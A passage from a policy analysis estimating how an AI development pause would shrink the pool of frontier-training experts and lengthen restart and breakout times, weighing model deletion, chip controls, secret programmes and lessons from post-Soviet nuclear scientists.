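- **a** is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over.
- **x** is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, assumed to be 65 per cent.
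- **θ** measures how widely experts differ in skill, assumed to be 0.5.
- **T** is the length of each career stage, 20 years.

If machines take over 5 per cent of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. At 30 per cent, it falls by about 0.35 points, from 2 per cent to 1.65. Ide presents these figures as an illustration rather than a forecast. He leaves out any new ideas that AI might produce and assumes that every entry-level task teaches something useful. The figures also describe a whole economy, so they are of little use for estimating how many AI engineers would lose their skills.

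Hiring has moved in the direction the model predicts. Brookings cites payroll data showing that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16 per cent relative to other workers, while employment of older people in the same jobs held steady. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hires also fits the prediction, although a company in a hurry would prefer experienced people anyway.

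There is some evidence of lost skill in other professions. Ide cites research in which junior staff in medicine and finance became worse at practical tasks after employers introduced surgical robots and automated financial tools. In an experiment that Brookings describes, consultants who used AI on a task it couldn't solve performed about 19 percentage points worse because they followed its confident wrong answers. That experiment tested whether people could catch mistakes, not whether they had stopped learning. Programmers might do better because running a program quickly exposes many errors.

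AI could instead speed up learning if it taught people rather than doing their work. Ide finds that AI advisers can partly make up for lost training but may also weaken the incentive to learn by doing. The Brookings commentary, by a university professor, accepts that AI tutors could work well but reports that students mostly ask for answers.

The effect could be large during a long pause, when newcomers would have to replace retiring veterans. The earlier estimate was 700 newcomers after thirty years, each with a quarter of a run lead's skill, which is equivalent to about 180 run leads. If the newcomers had let AI agents do most of their practice runs and had only a tenth of a run lead's skill, they would be equivalent to 70.

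### Three cases after a pause

What happened to existing models during a pause could matter as much as how many people were left.

| Existing models | Help available for a restart | Effect on human skill | Likely effect on restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in use | Current models, working chips and engineers who run both | People may delegate the work and learn less | Shortest, unless people can no longer spot the models' mistakes |
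| Restricted | Saved models, but perhaps fewer working chips and people used to running them | People do more of the permitted work themselves | Somewhat longer |
| Deleted | Only people, papers, code and logs | People do all the permitted work themselves | Longest, and close to the estimates that ignore AI |

These are judgements, because nobody has tried any of the three. Restricting AI models might preserve human skill better than leaving them in use. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which very accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn. People who learn also add to shared knowledge, for instance by posting a solution to a rare bug. In the model, once shared knowledge drops below a certain level, learning and knowledge can decline together.

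In the model, the best remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, long enough for people to rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on the agents' accuracy. Knowledge also survives better in professions with compulsory training. During an AI pause, companies could copy that by requiring engineers to complete some small training runs without AI help. Restricting AI agents alone would do little for skills that people can learn only on large runs.

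Complete deletion would be very hard to verify because anyone can download some of the best models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte to two bytes each, they take up 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Copying the files leaves the original unchanged, and a drive in a cupboard uses no electricity. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its disks, but they couldn't tell from that whether somebody had already made a copy.

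One surviving copy would be enough, because its owner could copy it again. If everyone who had the model decided independently whether to obey an order to delete it, then:

chance that every copy is gone = (chance that one holder deletes it)^(number of holders)

If each holder were 99 per cent likely to obey, the chance of complete deletion would be 37 per cent with 100 holders and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. Models that companies keep on their own servers would be easier to delete because fewer people have had access to them, though backups and stolen copies might survive.

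Running a hidden copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes a dozen or more current AI chips, so strict chip controls would do more to prevent its use than an order to delete it. Smaller open models can run on a single computer, but they would be less helpful in rebuilding a frontier laboratory.

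## Could a long pause shrink the pool enough to matter?

A smaller pool of experts matters only if it delays a restart long enough to change what somebody does. For a company in a race, a few weeks may be enough. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A government worried about a rival would therefore care about a delay of a year or so.

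Governments enforcing a worldwide pause would worry about breakout time, which is how long a country that broke the rules would need to build a dangerous model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China, and acknowledge that breakout could be quick if AI chips still existed. If the country had to spend an extra year or two relearning lost skills, other countries would have more time to notice and respond.

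Lost expertise adds to the delay only if relearning takes longer than everything else:

restart time ≈ time to relearn, or time to get chips and data centres working, whichever is longer

This assumes that engineers relearn their skills while large clusters are being built. But they can't practise large runs until those clusters exist, so some of the relearning would have to come afterwards.

### What could people still practise?

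Anthropic's delay has hardly any effect on skill, because research continues. Even if researchers stopped work entirely, the rates measured among Greek teachers imply that they would lose only 0.5 to 2 per cent of their skill in six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and says this estimate is probably slightly too low.

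The staff changes that came with it could have a more lasting effect. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now moving, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Those who go into alignment will probably keep their post-training skills, but they may get out of practice at directing a main run if they stay for years.

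Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait restricts help from AI rather than work by people, so it shouldn't make engineers less skilled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

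The draft agreement would go much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep running existing models, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

That still leaves room for a fair amount of practice. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, the largest legal model would have about 90 billion parameters:

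6 × N × 20N = 10^24, so N ≈ 91 billion

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s could finish the largest legal run in about a week, and 10,000 in just over a day. In runs this short, engineers could practise starting a run and coordinating the chips, but would rarely see faults that take weeks to appear. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter run would be about four times the legal limit.

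The draft would also restrict research on better training methods, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved ones. People could therefore keep up old recipes but get little practice at inventing new ones. Scher and colleagues want this restriction because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, the time until a model like Grok-3 fitted under the limit would be:

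ln(4.6 × 10^26 / 10^24) / ln 3 ≈ 5.6 years

Progress would probably slow without large runs to test ideas on. But banning only large runs might do little to stop experts from regaining today's capabilities, because they could learn to reach them with less computation.

A pause with no end date might disperse people faster than a fixed one, because most engineers would presumably settle into other careers if they had no return date to stay in practice for, such as two years away. A fixed pause could also become permanent, since nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe and the people who wanted the pause would still be there when it came up for renewal. Germany's halt to some nuclear power plants in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

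| Type of pause | What people could still practise | What would fade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |
| Ban on the largest runs only | Research and medium-sized runs | Handling faults that appear only at full scale |
| Draft agreement | Running existing models, and smaller runs with approved methods | Large runs and the invention of new methods |
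| Indefinite halt on the same terms | The same, but probably with fewer people | The same skills, plus apprenticeship as veterans leave |
| Ban on capability research, teaching and publication | Running existing models | Most training skills, with few newcomers to replace them |

The last type would be the hardest to enforce, because so much of the know-how is already public.

### How long might a restart take?

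The next table assumes a worldwide pause on the draft agreement's terms, with 2,000 to 5,000 experts at the start. The number left comes from the middle case of the cohort model, in which about 90 per cent remain after two years. The table also assumes that records, software and suitable chips survive, and that today's staff could plan and train a frontier model in about six months. The estimates exclude any help from stored AI models.

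| Length of pause | Original experts available | Restart time, no newcomers | Restart time, 50 newcomers a year | What else could limit a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,800–4,500 | 6–9 months | 6–9 months | Getting staff and chips back from other work |
| 10 years | 1,300–3,200 | 1–2 years | About 1 year | Investment, and software written for older chips |
| 30 years | 430–1,100 | 2–4 years | 1–2 years | Chip production and specialist suppliers |
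| 60 years | Almost none | 3–9 years | 1–3 years | The whole supply chain, and whether anyone wants to restart |

The restart times are judgements based on the one and a half to three years that new companies needed to approach the frontier, and on the roughly nine years that the whole field took to get from the transformer to today's models. The newcomers, about 380 after ten years and 700 after thirty, would have practised on runs of up to 10^24 operations.

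After a two-year pause, the loss of expertise would add three months at most. After ten years without newcomers, it would add 6 to 18 months, which is enough to matter to a company or a rival government. After thirty years, it would add 18 months to three and a half years, but a modest supply of newcomers would cut that to 6 to 18 months.

A worldwide loss of skill would also slow everyone down by a similar amount, so it would affect breakout time more than the race between companies. But a country that had kept its engineers in practice might gain a year or more on the others. Governments would therefore have a reason to maintain a reserve of experts, and the pool might shrink least in the countries best able to break the agreement.

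The fate of the chips could matter much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal would instead allow production to continue under monitoring, possibly with yearly limits so that no country could stockpile chips for a quick restart. AI chips typically last only a few years, so ending production completely would eventually have much the same effect as scrapping them.

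### Secret programmes

The argument for expecting a large loss of expertise is that people would leave quickly once the work was illegal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments made it a crime. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. For a pool of 2,000 to 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 20 to 500 people. Twenty is about half the number who worked on GPT-4's main run, while 500 could staff several such projects if a government brought them together.

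Some of the work would be easy to hide. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. A secret group could therefore keep its research skills, and perhaps improve on the published methods, while everyone else's skills faded.

But testing those ideas at full scale takes far more chips, which are harder to hide. The small number of experts would also help inspectors. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, a broader group than the expertise pool, and suggests interviewing those most likely to break the rules. Governments could also reward whistleblowers, as America's financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion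 since 2010.

These methods would probably work better against companies than against a determined state. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and kept developing them. If AI systems could do most of the research, watching people would also become less useful, because copies of a model are easier to hide than a staff of engineers. A pause might then shrink the public pool of experts but not the secret one that worried governments most.

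### Would cheaper chips make up for lost skill?

If chips kept improving during a pause, engineers would restart with much more computing power than they had before. Opponents of a pause fear that this unused capacity, often called a hardware overhang, would cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The amount of computation a dollar could buy from graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, then:

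improvement after t years = 2^(t / 2.5)

That is 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. Extra computing power can partly compensate for inexperience. After ten years, a team that wasted three-quarters of its computing time on failed runs could still train the old model for a quarter of the original cost.

History offers little support for a sudden jump after a pause. A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one case, the land speed record, in which an outside event paused progress and growth was faster afterwards. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939. Engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft, and when a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite get back to the earlier trend.

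Such cases might be rare, because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and students move to other fields while it lasts. AI developers are also among the main buyers of AI chips, so a pause would remove much of the money for improving the chips. The draft agreement's possible limits on chip production would reduce the stockpile further.

But the search was for technologies that caught up with their old trend, and a restart only has to regain an old level. Cheaper chips could help a team do that sooner, even if the field never made up the lost years. Better hardware is therefore a reason to prefer the lower restart times in the table, especially after a ten-year pause. After thirty or sixty years, the chips might be so different that engineers would need longer to adapt the old software, which would offset some of the advantage.

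### What would happen to safety expertise?

A pause would give safety researchers more time, but it could also make them less skilled. Many of them test their ideas by training models, using much the same methods as the people who make models more capable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model of that size to study, so they relied heavily on theory and toy experiments. Critics of a pause expect researchers to return to that kind of work, and wrong ideas to persist because nobody can test them.

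That comparison is too pessimistic if today's models stay available. Researchers could study them for years, and the draft agreement would still allow some training. The methods that AI agents found in the Anthropic experiment reduced bad behaviour in small open models, so useful safety research doesn't always require training a frontier model. It is less clear how researchers would stay prepared for problems that appear only in more capable models.

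Losing safety researchers to other jobs could prolong the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years. If those researchers left, that record might never exist. Lifland also thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown.

People who can train a 90-billion-parameter model and correct its faults could also help restart frontier training. Maintaining a strong safety workforce would therefore slow the loss of know-how that lengthens breakout time. Keeping safety researchers still seems worthwhile, because losing that know-how would add a few years at most to breakout time, and chip controls could add more.

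### Paying experts to stay or to leave

Governments could speed up the loss of expertise by paying people to move to other fields, or slow it by paying them to stay in practice. The United States faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left nuclear weapons scientists without work. It feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Libya or North Korea.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes the response, which was part of Cooperative Threat Reduction. The United States gave senior Russian weapon scientists grants so that they could keep working without going abroad. Other projects opened Russia's closed nuclear cities and set up partnerships with Western companies, which were supposed to give the scientists peaceful jobs.

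Fifteen years later, the effort to find scientists new jobs had made slow progress. Many scientists emigrated to the West, but the mass departure to hostile states never happened. The grants may not be the reason, because in Carrigan's account countries building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreign experts for important work. They trained their own people instead, often by sending them to foreign laboratories under civilian programmes.

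South Africa built nuclear expertise by sending scientists abroad to train. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Officials who worried about scientists leaving Russia paid little attention to foreigners going there to learn. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

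Iran's experience also gives a rough idea of how much missing tacit knowledge can set back a program. Its centrifuges, which spin at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, kept breaking apart. Engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance them. Before learning this, Iran lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan thinks, probably weeks of work. This was one problem among many, but it delayed the program without permanently blocking it.

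To avoid Russia's blind spot, inspectors during an AI pause would need to track not only today's run leads but also students, visiting researchers and engineers on permitted runs, who are the people most likely to replace them. Moving veterans into other work would probably be easier than it was in Russia, but keeping them in practice would be expensive. Paying 2,000 to 5,000 people an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year. A large government could afford that, since the United States has spent several billion dollars a year on its nuclear weapon laboratories since testing stopped.
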